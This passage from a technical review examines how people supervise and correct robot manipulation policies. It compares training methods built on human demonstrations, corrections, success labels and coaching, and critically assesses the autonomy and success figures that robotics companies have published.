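Frequent unnecessary requests may also cause alert fatigue, in which people start to ignore warnings. Jiang and colleagues give this as a reason to ask less often, but they did not measure it, and ten-minute sessions are probably too short to reveal it. The closest evidence is from the ThriftyDAgger study, where SafeDAgger interrupted people almost three times as often as ThriftyDAgger. Participants found SafeDAgger more frustrating and matched about half as many cards when using it.

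### One operator for many robots

The number of robots that one person can control is called fan-out. It depends on how often each robot needs help and how long the help takes. Suppose that one operator serves 20 robots, each of which makes three requests an hour, and each request takes 50 seconds. The share of the hour that the operator spends helping is

$$\frac{20 \times 3 \times 50}{3600} \approx 0.83.$$

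With 20 robots, the operator is busy 83% of the time, before counting any queue. With 24, the operator would have no free time. If the 50 seconds exclude the handover, and that takes another 10 seconds, even 20 robots would fill the whole hour.

Requests arrive at irregular intervals, so some robots have to wait. If each robot works for an average of 20 minutes between requests, and both the intervals and the lengths of the requests follow exponential distributions, the average wait is about 96 seconds and about two of the 20 robots are out of action at any time. This calculation accounts for waiting robots making no new requests, which lowers the operator's workload to about 74%. With 30 robots, the average wait would exceed five minutes, and about seven would be out of action.

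Many of the requests may be unnecessary. In the earlier example, there were 140 alarms per 1,000 rollouts. At that rate, a robot that attempted about 21 tasks an hour would make three requests an hour, and two of them would be false alarms. Jiang's robot asked much more often, about 64 times an hour even with the learned policy. Each recovery took 11 seconds on average, so five such robots would have kept one person busy almost all the time.

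Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, compared ways to choose which robots to help when several need it at once. They used 100 robots and 10 supervisors, all simulated. Their method normally gives priority to robots that cannot continue without a reset, then to those whose policy is uncertain, then to those at risk of getting stuck. It achieved up to 8.8 times as much reward per unit of supervisor time as the alternatives.

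The advantage was small when two people supervised four real arms that pushed blocks. Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty poorly predicted when the robots needed help because people often choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. A policy trained on those choices may be uncertain even when any of its options would work. The researchers also modeled supervisors as always knowing what is happening and switching between robots without delay, so they probably overestimate how many robots a person can serve.

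Dividing the work between people can reduce some of these delays. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) tested a nursing robot with 20 participants in pairs, with one person in each pair working remotely and the other near the robot. Tasks took less time when a program assigned each request to one of them.

*HELP* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which two people supervise twelve robots. One controls robots remotely through a virtual-reality headset. The other spends much of the time watching the robots on site, and also resets scenes and decides when a robot needs help. A predictive model can also trigger a takeover request.

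## Training experiments: which kind of supervision fixes what

When a person helps a robot through a task, developers can use the recording to train the next version of the policy. What the policy can learn depends on what the recording contains. A demonstration has good actions from start to finish, a correction has them only after the person takes over, and a success label has no actions.

Most of the methods below adapt the same imitation rule. Let $\ell_\theta(A,o)$ be the imitation loss, which is low when a policy with parameters $\theta$ is likely to produce the action chunk $A$ from the images and instruction $o$. Ordinary post-training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over a set $D$ of demonstrated chunks:

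$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,A)\sim D}\,[\ell_\theta(A,o)].$$

Other kinds of supervision change what goes into $D$, attach a label to each chunk, or compare two chunks with each other.

### New demonstrations at the site

If the training data do not determine the right action for an unfamiliar object, the most direct remedy is to record a person handling that object with the robot. In simulations by Xiao and colleagues, such targeted data raised π0.5's success rate by 72.4 percentage points. Physical Intelligence reports that adding one customer's laundry recordings to pre-training halved interventions per load.

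Demonstrations are expensive because every hour of data needs a robot, an operator and a reset, as Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*. They also list failures and recoveries among the things robot datasets still lack.

Results in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* allow a comparison between more demonstrations and corrections. The researchers fine-tuned X-VLA, a pre-trained VLA, on 10 or 30 demonstrations of each task. They also further trained the 10-demonstration version on five rollouts that an operator had corrected, using either HG-DAgger, which imitates the corrections, or PHIL, which also uses the plans that the operator rejected.

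| Task | 10 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations | 10, plus 5 corrected rollouts (HG-DAgger) | 10, plus 5 corrected rollouts (PHIL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 32% | 60% | 32% | 64% |
| Putting a carrot in a pot | 40% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Putting a lemon in a drawer | 0% | 0% | 68% | 92% |

Each success rate comes from 25 rollouts, so a difference of 25 percentage points could be due to chance. The clearest case is the lemon task, in which the robot had to open a drawer, put the lemon in and close the drawer. With 20 extra demonstrations, it completed more of these stages on average (53% instead of 37%), but never all three in one rollout. The corrected rollouts covered the situations in which this policy got stuck, which the demonstrations apparently did not. On the towel task, extra demonstrations seem to have helped more than imitating a few corrections.

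### Corrections during rollouts

HG-DAgger (Kelly et al., 2019) replaces DAgger's labelling with takeovers. A person watches the robot and takes control when they think it necessary, and HG-DAgger adds the part they control to the dataset $D$. A later method, Sirius, also trains on the robot's own actions, and weights each action by an estimate of how much the person trusted it.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study by Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, applied HG-DAgger to π0 on several robots at once. The program used a chunk only if a person had supplied every action in it. It also dropped the first few chunks after each takeover, when operators tend to hesitate or move abruptly. Across five tasks, such as folding a T-shirt and packing a phone into its box, mean success rose from 36.3% after demonstrations to 81.0% after corrections. Each policy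 had 120 trials per task. The study did not compare the corrections with a matching number of extra demonstrations, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

Corrections from a single robot made the policy worse on the harder tasks, perhaps because the policy adapted too closely to one machine and one operator's habits. Adding robots helped at first, but performance then levelled off on two tasks and fell on a third, in which the robot screws a stool together.

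In HG-DAgger, training usually waits until the operators have finished collecting corrections. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, describe a system called TIDE that updates the policy while the robot is still working. It records whether the person or the policy produced each action, and gives a chunk of 50 actions the label $s$ = "human" or $s$ = "policy" if they all came from the same source. It leaves out mixed chunks and discards every rollout that did not end in success. The training rule becomes

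$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\ell_\theta(A,o,s)],$$

and during use the label is always set to "human". The policy can thus learn from its own successful work without treating it as equivalent to a person's. After every five successful rollouts, the robot receives a new version of the policy.

The researchers tested TIDE on a two-armed robot with four tasks, including fitting a screwdriver bit into a holder and packing a chain into a box. Each training session took less than an hour. For the screwdriver bit, a person controlled the robot for 48 seconds of the 21.6 minutes of successful rollouts. After training, the policy completed an average of 80.0% of the task's steps without a person's help. A version without the labels completed 65.0%, and a version trained only on the human chunks completed 67.5%. Each average comes from 20 rollouts, so the evidence that the labels matter is fairly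 weak.

TIDE outperformed the same policy trained on an equal amount of new demonstrations. It did only slightly better than a version that kept the policy fixed while collecting corrections for the same length of time and trained on them afterwards. Compared with that version, TIDE completed two more of the 20 rollouts on the chain task, one more on each of two towel tasks and the same number on the screwdriver bit task. Updating the policy during the session therefore made improvements available sooner but had little effect on its final performance.

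### Outcome labels and value estimates

A success label takes a second to give and requires no skill at remote control. But a rollout may contain thousands of actions, and the label does not identify which ones mattered. Reinforcement learning estimates this from many attempts. HIL-SERL, which Luo and colleagues published in 2025, combines reinforcement learning with demonstrations and corrections on real robots.

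Amin and colleagues extended this combination to a large VLA with a method called Recap, which they used to train π*0.6. It runs in a loop:

1. The robot attempts the task. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes step in with a correction.
2. A second model, the value function, learns to estimate from the images how many steps remain until the task is done.
3. A program uses these estimates to mark each action chunk as better or worse than expected.
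4. The policy trains on all the chunks, with this mark as an extra input. During use, the input is always set to "better".

If every step costs 1, the value $V(o_t)$ is minus the expected number of remaining steps, with a large penalty for failure. The advantage of the next $N$ steps is the difference between what happened and what the value function predicted:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_t = -N + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

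Suppose a shirt is half folded and an estimated 100 steps from finished. If 50 steps later the estimate is 30, the advantage is $-50 - 30 + 100 = 20$, so these actions saved 20 steps. If the cloth slipped and the estimate is still 90, the advantage is $-40$. The only human input in this calculation is the label at the end of each attempt.

Recap trains on the bad chunks as well as the good ones, although imitating only the good ones would be simpler. It keeps the bad ones because the policy can learn from the contrast, and because an attempt that failed at the end may have begun well. Amin and colleagues cite a result that a policy conditioned on the "better" mark improves on the policy that collected the data, provided that the probability of the mark rises with the advantage. The advantages must also be correct, because a value function that scores a badly folded shirt as a good one will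 mark the wrong actions.

On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Corrections alone usually do little to increase speed. With Recap, people still have to label the attempts, reset the scene and provide some expert corrections.

### When the person's correction is poor

Recap and HG-DAgger normally treat human corrections as good examples. *ROVE* questions this for humanoid robots. To take over, an operator in a motion-capture suit must first match the robot's posture, then control its arms, waist and fingers without feeling what it touches. Even skilled operators often begin by hesitating or pulling the hand back.

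ROVE therefore divides each corrected rollout into the robot's own attempt, an adaptation stage in which the operator gets used to the controls, and a recovery stage in which the task moves forward. It applies a penalty of 500 steps at the end of the adaptation stage, so the value function gives low values to the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling after it. To make the value estimates optimistic, ROVE weights the squared error by 0.7 when an outcome is better than the estimate and by 0.3 when it is worse. If some recoveries from a state went well and others badly, the estimate therefore lies closer to the good ones. Finally, ROVE marks the 30% of chunks with the highest advantages as good and trains the policy as Recap does.

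Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% for erasing marks from a whiteboard (20 trials per test) and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread into a toaster (30 trials per test). Operators controlled the robot for 25.5% of the time in the corrected whiteboard rollouts and 4.5% in the toaster rollouts. Each takeover needed two people, because a supervisor watched for failures while the operator got into position.

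When the researchers trained HG-DAgger on the same robot recordings, the policy did worse on both tasks than one trained on demonstrations alone, and it often hesitated. The same method had raised success from 36.3% to 81.0% on AgiBot's wheeled two-armed robots. The two results come from different tasks and policies, but they suggest that imitating corrections works only if people can control the robot well.

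### Practice without new corrections

Once a policy succeeds fairly often, it may be able to improve without further corrections. In *Value as Memory*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) first trained π0.5 with demonstrations and corrections, then let it practise with success labels alone. On three tasks, including assembling a box, updating the policy frequently during practice led to a success rate 32.8 percentage points higher than collecting the data first and training later, with the same number of training steps. This advantage is much larger than TIDE's, possibly because the robot kept practising after the corrections ended, so each improved version could reach later parts of the task and learn from them.

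The same study also gave the policy its recent value estimates as an input. Two moments in a task can look almost alike but require different actions, and the estimates indicate whether the task has been progressing or has stalled. Adding them raised success by another 29.4 points over a version without them.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* shared practice among as many as 96 robots. The robots started with the policies that had reached 81.0% through corrections, and people then supplied only success labels and resets. The training method, FERT, imitates successful rollouts but uses the failures to choose which parts to practise:

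1. When a rollout fails, the program takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end.
2. It searches the whole fleet's successful rollouts for the ten segments that match this clip best, allowing for differences in speed.
3. It extends each segment by a second on either side.
4. Training then samples these segments more often than the rest.

If one robot keeps dropping the charger, for instance, the policy trains more on segments in which other robots held the charger in a similar position and then succeeded.

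| Task | Robots in training | Failure rate after corrections | Failure rate after shared practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| Plugging in a charger and putting a phone away | 16 | 40.0% | 2.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| Packing a phone and accessories | 96 | 20.8% | 1.7% |

These tests used two robots that had contributed no training data. The mean success rate was 97.3%, compared with 80.6% for six people who did the same tasks by remote control. Selecting successful attempts from thousands makes it possible for a policy to outperform people, which it probably would not have done by only imitating them.

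The search for relevant segments was essential. In a test with 16 robots on the phone-packing task, FERT improved the policy from 79.2% to 86.7%. When the program instead sampled all successful segments equally often, the policy fell to 64.2%. Training with only eight robots also left the policy worse than before at phone packing and stool assembly. The researchers suspect that small fleets do not produce enough varied successes. The method is also unlikely to help with a task at which every robot always fails, because there would be no successful segment to imitate.

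The method requires less expert control, but it still needs human work. In one day, the 96 robots tried to pack the phone 9,834 times, about 24 times a minute, and after each attempt a person had to label the outcome and empty the box. If that took 30 seconds, it would add up to about 82 hours of work, or 12 people working the whole time. They would need less training than remote operators, but a customer might not have them.

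### Preferences between two plans

PHIL, the method in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, records both the operator's correction and what the robot was about to do. The operator previews the next 1.5 seconds of planned movement through a headset and takes over if the plan looks wrong. During the takeover, the policy keeps producing plans, but the robot does not execute them. PHIL pairs each rejected plan $A^-$ with the movements $A^+$ that the robot made instead, starting from the same position and lasting the same time.

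Training adds the following loss to ordinary imitation of the demonstrations:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(A^-,o) - \ell_\theta(A^+,o)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the rule separates the two. The loss falls as the correction becomes more likely relative to the rejected plan. If the robot was about to reach for the pot before it had the carrot, HG-DAgger would only make reaching for the carrot more likely, while PHIL also counts against reaching for the pot.

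With five corrected rollouts per condition, PHIL reached a mean success rate of 70.3% with a small policy, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger, and 76.9% with X-VLA, compared with 57.8%. But PHIL's operators had the preview and HG-DAgger's did not. Further tests with the small policy separate the effect of the preview from the rest of the difference. The averages below cover four tasks with 25 rollouts each, and the starting policies averaged 16%.

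| Training rule | Corrections without preview | Corrections with preview | Mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Preference (PHIL) | 31% | 54% | 12% |

The preview alone made little difference to HG-DAgger, and the preference rule did not help without the preview. The two together did well, but imitating a mixture of three rollouts without the preview and two with it did about as well (52%). This fits the theory that a policy needs examples of both recovering and staying on course. But PHIL did very badly with the same mixture. The cause is unclear, but a company reusing older corrections would have to be careful with PHIL.

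The timing of corrections also affected how the robots behaved in successful rollouts. Without the preview, operators usually step in after a mistake, so the correction starts with a recovery movement. Policies that imitated these corrections made 214 needless recovery movements in 120 successful rollouts, compared with 21 for policies that imitated corrections made with the preview.

### Verbal coaching

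If a robot fails only because it picks the wrong next step, a person can correct it without touching the controls. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 only partly completed the air fryer task by itself but did much better with step-by-step spoken instructions.

After several coached attempts, the researchers used the coach's instructions to fine-tune the high-level policy that writes the next step. Each training example paired what the robot saw with the coach's instruction at that point, such as opening the fryer. The part that controls the arms did not change. After this training, the robot could do the task without a coach, and it needed no new demonstrations by remote control.

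Coaching could therefore suit customers who know how their appliances work but cannot operate a robot arm. The policy must already be able to perform each step of the task and follow instructions reliably. If the gripper keeps slipping off the fryer's handle, a better instruction may not help. Ai and colleagues do not report how many coached attempts or how much of the coach's time the air fryer task required, so it is hard to tell whether coaching takes less effort than demonstrations.

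### Comparisons at equal human effort

None of these studies compares methods by the total time people spent controlling, watching, labelling and resetting, though several hold one part of that effort fixed.

| Study | What was equal | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| *ROVE* against HG-DAgger | The robot recordings | ROVE's value function also learned from 180 videos of people per task |
| PHIL against HG-DAgger, both with preview | The corrections | Only the training rule |
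| TIDE against new demonstrations | The amount of robot data and training | How long a person had to control the robot |
| FERT against Recap and RLT | The starting policy | The number of robots, and whether people gave further corrections |

How much human time TIDE saves depends on what is counted. Recording 21.6 minutes of demonstrations requires continuous control throughout, while TIDE needed 48 seconds of control. But someone had to watch the robot for the rest of the session. With one robot, the supervisor saves effort but hardly any time. To save time, they would have to watch several robots at once or rely on the robots' requests for help, which may come too late.

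FERT's mean success rate was 11.5 points higher than Recap's and 12.3 points higher than that of RLT, which trains a small addition to the policy on a single robot. This does not show which method makes the best use of human effort. FERT used 16 to 96 robots and needed many resets but no further corrections, while Recap and RLT received some corrections. The researchers also ran only one round of Recap, which is designed to be repeated. As in most of these studies, the team that developed the new method also set up the methods it was compared with.

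### Other sites and old skills

A repair is more useful if it also works on other robots and in other buildings. FERT's test robots were new to the policy, but they were the same model and did the same tasks, and all the training took place at one site. The results show that a repair can carry over to another robot, but not to another building. That is still useful for a company with a large fleet. TIDE, PHIL and ROVE were tested only on the tasks and robots that the corrections came from. Recap provides some evidence of wider use. Amin and colleagues report that π*0.6 folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, although a single run does not measure how much performance fell there.

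Whether a repair damages other skills is largely unknown, because most of these experiments train a separate policy for each task. Testing a policy on fitting screwdriver bits won't show whether it can still fold towels. TIDE draws one sixth of its training samples from its original demonstrations, and PHIL also keeps training on its original demonstrations to limit forgetting, but in both cases these demonstrations show only the task being trained. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether skills last.

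Training can also worsen performance on the task it is meant to improve. This happened with corrections from one robot, with shared practice among eight robots, and with imitation of clumsy takeovers on a humanoid. It would be sensible to keep using the old version until the new one has done better in enough trials.

Another way to protect old skills is to add the new data to the general model's training data. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on its usual broad data together with recordings that π*0.6 had produced during Recap training. The resulting model matched the specialised versions' success rates at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, and was faster than they were at building boxes and folding varied laundry. A version trained without the labels for speed, quality and mistakes did worse on all these tasks, and so did a version trained without the robots' own recordings.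 This approach keeps many skills in one model, but it requires retraining a large model on all the data, which few customers could do themselves.

### Which supervision helped with which failure

The results below come from different robots and tasks, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable between rows.

| Failure | Supervision that helped | Result | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data lack the right action for an object or scene | New demonstrations | π0.5 gained 72.4 points in simulation | An operator who can do the task with this robot |
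| The robot drifts into situations that the demonstrations do not cover | Corrections | Mean success rose from 36.3% to 81.0% on five tasks | Smooth takeovers, preferably on several robots |
| Corrections contain fumbling | Corrections filtered by a value estimate | Success rose from 45% to 80% and from 56.7% to 86.7% on a humanoid | A value function that recognises progress |
| The robot succeeds only some of the time | Success labels | Mean success rose from 81.0% to 97.3% on five tasks | Many attempts, some of them successful, and many resets |
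| The robot is too slow | Success labels and some corrections, with a value estimate | Successes per hour more than doubled on some tasks | Repeated practice |
| The planned movement is visibly wrong | Preferences | Mean success was 54%, against 40% for imitating the same corrections | A preview, and no mixing with other corrections |
| The robot can do each step but chooses the wrong one | Verbal coaching | The air fryer task went from a partial attempt to working without a coach | A policy that follows new instructions |

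## Reports from robots at work

Companies that put robots to work for customers still keep people ready to take over. It is hard to tell how much those people do, because each company chooses its own measure and which results to publish.

Some of the most detailed figures come from Weave and Ultra, two companies that run Physical Intelligence's models on their own robots. Both describe their experience in *The Physical Intelligence Layer*, which Physical Intelligence (2026) published in February.

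### Laundry and online orders

Weave's robots fold laundry for businesses around San Francisco, including a laundromat. Remote specialists step in when a robot cannot produce a presentable fold on its own. Weave measured the autonomy share, the fraction of working time in which no person controls the robot. It found a large increase from π0.5 to π0.6, but published only a bar chart without exact percentages.

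Weave also compared two versions of π0.6. The one with Weave's recordings in its pre-training data needed 50% fewer interventions per full load of laundry. It also had 42% fewer cases where the robot missed at least two grasps in a row.

The scale of Weave's chart ends at 20 interventions per load, so the better version needed at most 10. If a load contained 30 garments, 10 interventions could still mean that a person helped with a third of them.

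Weave does not report how many loads it counted. If it tested each version on one load, a difference as large as 16 interventions versus 8 would occur by chance about 15% of the time. If it tested each version on ten loads and got the same averages, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

Because the recordings went into pre-training, a customer who only fine-tunes a finished model may not get the same benefit.

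Ultra's robots pack online orders in American warehouses. One of them worked a full shift at a customer's site with π0.6 at 96.4% autonomy, while a remote team stood by. Ultra does not give the length of the shift. If it was eight hours, or 480 minutes, people controlled the robot for

$$(1 - 0.964) \times 480 \approx 17 \text{ minutes}.$$

Those 17 minutes could mean very different working days for the remote team, depending on how long each intervention lasted.

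| Average intervention | Interventions in the shift | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | about 104 | just under 5 minutes |
| 30 seconds | about 35 | 14 minutes |
| 2 minutes | about 9 | 56 minutes |

If an operator also needed 10 seconds to look at the scene before each takeover, the operator's work would double in the first case and increase by only 8% in the last. In principle, one person could give 27 robots this much control, but handovers and queues would reduce that number.

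The autonomy share also leaves out time spent watching and waiting. Nobody is controlling a robot while it waits for an operator, so a company could count the wait as autonomous time. With 35 interventions and a one-minute wait before each, the robot would stand idle for 35 minutes without changing the 96.4%. Warehouse staff may also refill supplies or clear jams, and Ultra does not report how much of this work they did.

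It is also unclear how typical the shift was, because Ultra has a fleet of robots across the United States but gives the autonomy share for only one shift at one site. For the fleet more generally, it reports that π0.6 had a higher success rate than π0.5, and that adding Ultra's data to pre-training increased items packed per hour. Unlike Weave's comparisons, these have 95% confidence intervals.

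Ultra's staff also noticed that π0.6 followed instructions better and tried more varied ways to recover in unusual situations. Both changes could reduce the need for help, but Ultra does not measure their effects separately. The remote team's interventions become training data for the next model, so the 17 minutes are partly meant to reduce the time needed later.

### Sorting parts at Mercedes-Benz

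In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a pilot with the robot maker Apptronik on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 took metal brackets from a bin of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the whole job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), the robot succeeded 96% of the time.

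That is far above the 40% the same model scored at folding trousers in the laboratory, but the factory job was narrower and the model had several weeks of post-training for it. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, writes that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, reported only a small drop in performance when the robot moved to the real line. This is encouraging, although Cardenas did not give a figure for the drop.

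凤凰网科技 points out that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line. The 95% interval for the true success rate would run from 80% to 99% with 24 successes in 25 trials, but from 95% to 97% with 960 in 1,000.

The published accounts also don't specify what counted as one attempt. If an attempt was a single bracket, a car needed ten brackets, and errors were independent, the robot would fill a container without a mistake only 66% of the time. If an attempt was a whole container, the robot would fill 24 out of 25 containers correctly.

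The companies also did not give an intervention rate. The robot worked autonomously, according to the reports, but someone may have had to pick up dropped brackets, restart the program or check the containers before they reached the line. One commenter quoted by 智东西 argued that the 4% of attempts that failed are what matter on an assembly line. At one attempt a minute, that rate would mean about 19 failures in eight hours. Whether that is tolerable depends on how quickly a person can notice and fix each one.

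People had been teaching these robots for some time before the pilot. In March 2025, the trade magazine Assembly reported that Mercedes-Benz employees had passed on their production knowledge to Apollo robots through remote control and augmented reality. Some of the later work of diagnosing failures may no longer need a person. According to 智东西, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon can watch a video of a failed task, suggest a cause, and test a fix in simulation or on a real robot.

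Writing on the blog of the hosting company Donweb on 26 November, Ariel Blanco found neither a public protocol for the pilot nor an independent measurement. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports a larger plan announced by Apptronik, under which the logistics company GXO may take that many Apollo robots over four years if trials succeed. The agreement shows commercial interest in the robots, but the condition means that GXO has yet to be convinced they can do the work.

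### NEO and its remote operators

Homes are harder for robots to work in than packing stations because the rooms, objects and requests vary much more. NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is meant for housework and costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. In July, Mielnik (2026) wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that 1X expected to bring NEO to American homes in late 2026 and that the robot would rely on operators at first.

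1X plans to have AI do some tasks and remote operators do the rest, according to *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026). The company hopes to enter homes early, collect data there and gradually make the robot more autonomous. Ultra uses corrections in the same way, but 1X is starting with a product that needs much more help.

In July, 1X showed NEO's new hands changing a light bulb, building with Lego and picking grapes. 钟 cites a *Wired* report that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely. The video is therefore good evidence of what the hands can do but weak evidence that a policy can make them do it. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, also judged that the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

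NEO was on sale by late October, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). This seems to involve more remote control than the division of labour that 钟 describes. A sale can be an order for later delivery, so we can't tell from sales how many of the robots are working in homes.

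Whether such a service can pay for itself will depend largely on the autonomy share. Suppose a subscriber uses NEO for two hours a day, or 60 hours a month. If an operator controlled it the whole time, the subscription would bring in about $8 per hour of the operator's work, before subtracting the cost of the robot. At Ultra's autonomy share of 96.4%, the operator would work for only about two hours a month, and the subscription would bring in about $230 per hour of the operator's work.

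Remote help also reduces privacy, which Mielnik mentions as a concern. An operator who steers a robot around a home can see the people and belongings in it, and recordings kept for training may preserve what the operator saw. In the ask-or-continue rule, this loss of privacy counts against asking for help. Asking for help with a towel intrudes less in a laundromat than in someone's bathroom.

### Why the measures cannot be compared directly

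Ultra's 96.4% is a share of time and the Mercedes-Benz pilot's 96% is a share of attempts, so the two can't be compared directly. To convert one into the other, we would need to know how often the robot makes an attempt and how long a person takes to deal with a failure.

If a robot needs $\lambda$ interventions an hour and each lasts $d$ hours on average, its autonomy share is

$$A = 1 - \lambda d.$$

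A robot that makes 60 attempts an hour and fails in 4% of them needs 2.4 interventions an hour, at one per failure. Its autonomy share is 99.7% if a person fixes each failure in 5 seconds, 96% if each fix takes a minute, and 80% if each takes five minutes. The success rate is 96% in all three cases.

Different measures can rank two robots in opposite orders. In this invented example, two robots pack orders for an hour, and each intervention prevents the robot from failing to pack one item.

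| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Items packed per hour | 120 | 150 |
| Interventions per hour | 1 | 12 |
| Average intervention | 6 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Autonomy share | 90% | 95% |
| Success rate without help | 99.2% | 92% |
| Success rate with help | 100% | 100% |

Robot B has the higher throughput and autonomy share, while Robot A has the higher success rate without help and interrupts people less often. The customers who receive the parcels would not notice any difference, but a warehouse with a dedicated remote team might prefer B, and a small shop where the only person available is serving customers might prefer A.

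Weave's figure for interventions per load is also hard to interpret, because loads vary in duration and number of garments. If a robot folds faster but needs the same number of interventions per load, it will need more interventions per hour. A company can also raise throughput by giving the robot only the easier items.

Other companies use measures that are even harder to interpret. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, cites a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which Agility Robotics reports about 98% "operational accuracy" for its humanoid Digit. The robot had moved about 25,000 totes (storage boxes) at facilities of the manufacturer Schaeffler. If each error affected one tote, 98% accuracy would mean about 500 errors. The percentage alone does not show whether a tote counted as accurate when a person had helped.

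Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 11 months at a BMW plant, according to Sellers. That total is good evidence of sustained work, but it does not show how much help the robots needed, because a robot with a person constantly beside it could reach the same total.

A useful report would give the number of attempts, the success rate with and without help, the number and length of interventions, and the time the robot spent waiting. It would also count the hours of everyone who watched, reset or repaired the robot. A buyer could use those figures to calculate most of the other measures and to compare the human work the robot needed with the work it replaced.

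### Who collected the evidence

Nearly all of these figures come from companies with an interest in the result. Physical Intelligence published Weave's and Ultra's accounts on its website to show that its models are useful, and Weave and Ultra sell robots that run on those models. Google DeepMind supplied the model in the Mercedes-Benz pilot, and Assembly reports that Mercedes-Benz, the customer, has invested in Apptronik. The figures may still be accurate, but these interests make it more likely that the companies chose a good shift or site to publish.

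The sites also suit current policies. Sellers notes that the humanoids at work in warehouses and car plants each do one task in one controlled area. Developers can collect data for exactly that task, and a person is usually nearby. The same models would probably need at least as much supervision in a varied home.

Videos are weaker evidence than any of these reports, because viewers often cannot tell whether a person is controlling the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at labels on ten videos from six robot makers in October. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as autonomous, one from AgiBot was partly labelled, and five had no statement about autonomy. The remaining one, from 1X, was not checked. These labels are only the makers' claims, and a missing one does not prove that a person was steering. But 1X's launch post for NEO had more than 69 million impressions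 and no such label in its text, so many people may have formed their idea of the robot without knowing how much of its behaviour was remotely controlled.

The market researcher IDC, cited by Sellers, estimates that manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. About 30% went into real-world work, up from about 16% in 2025, and most of the rest went to places such as laboratories, schools and exhibitions. These figures only count shipments, so they do not show how well the robots worked or how much supervision they needed.

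Accidents and damage need to be recorded separately, because a robot with a high autonomy share can still have rare but serious failures. Neither Weave nor Ultra reports how often its robots damaged goods or injured anyone. Even a record with no incidents would have to be long to be reassuring. If a robot completes $n$ independent shifts without an incident, the 95% upper confidence limit on its incident rate is roughly $3/n$ per shift. After 300 shifts without an incident, the true rate could still be one incident per 100 shifts, or about one incident per shift across a fleet of 100 robots.
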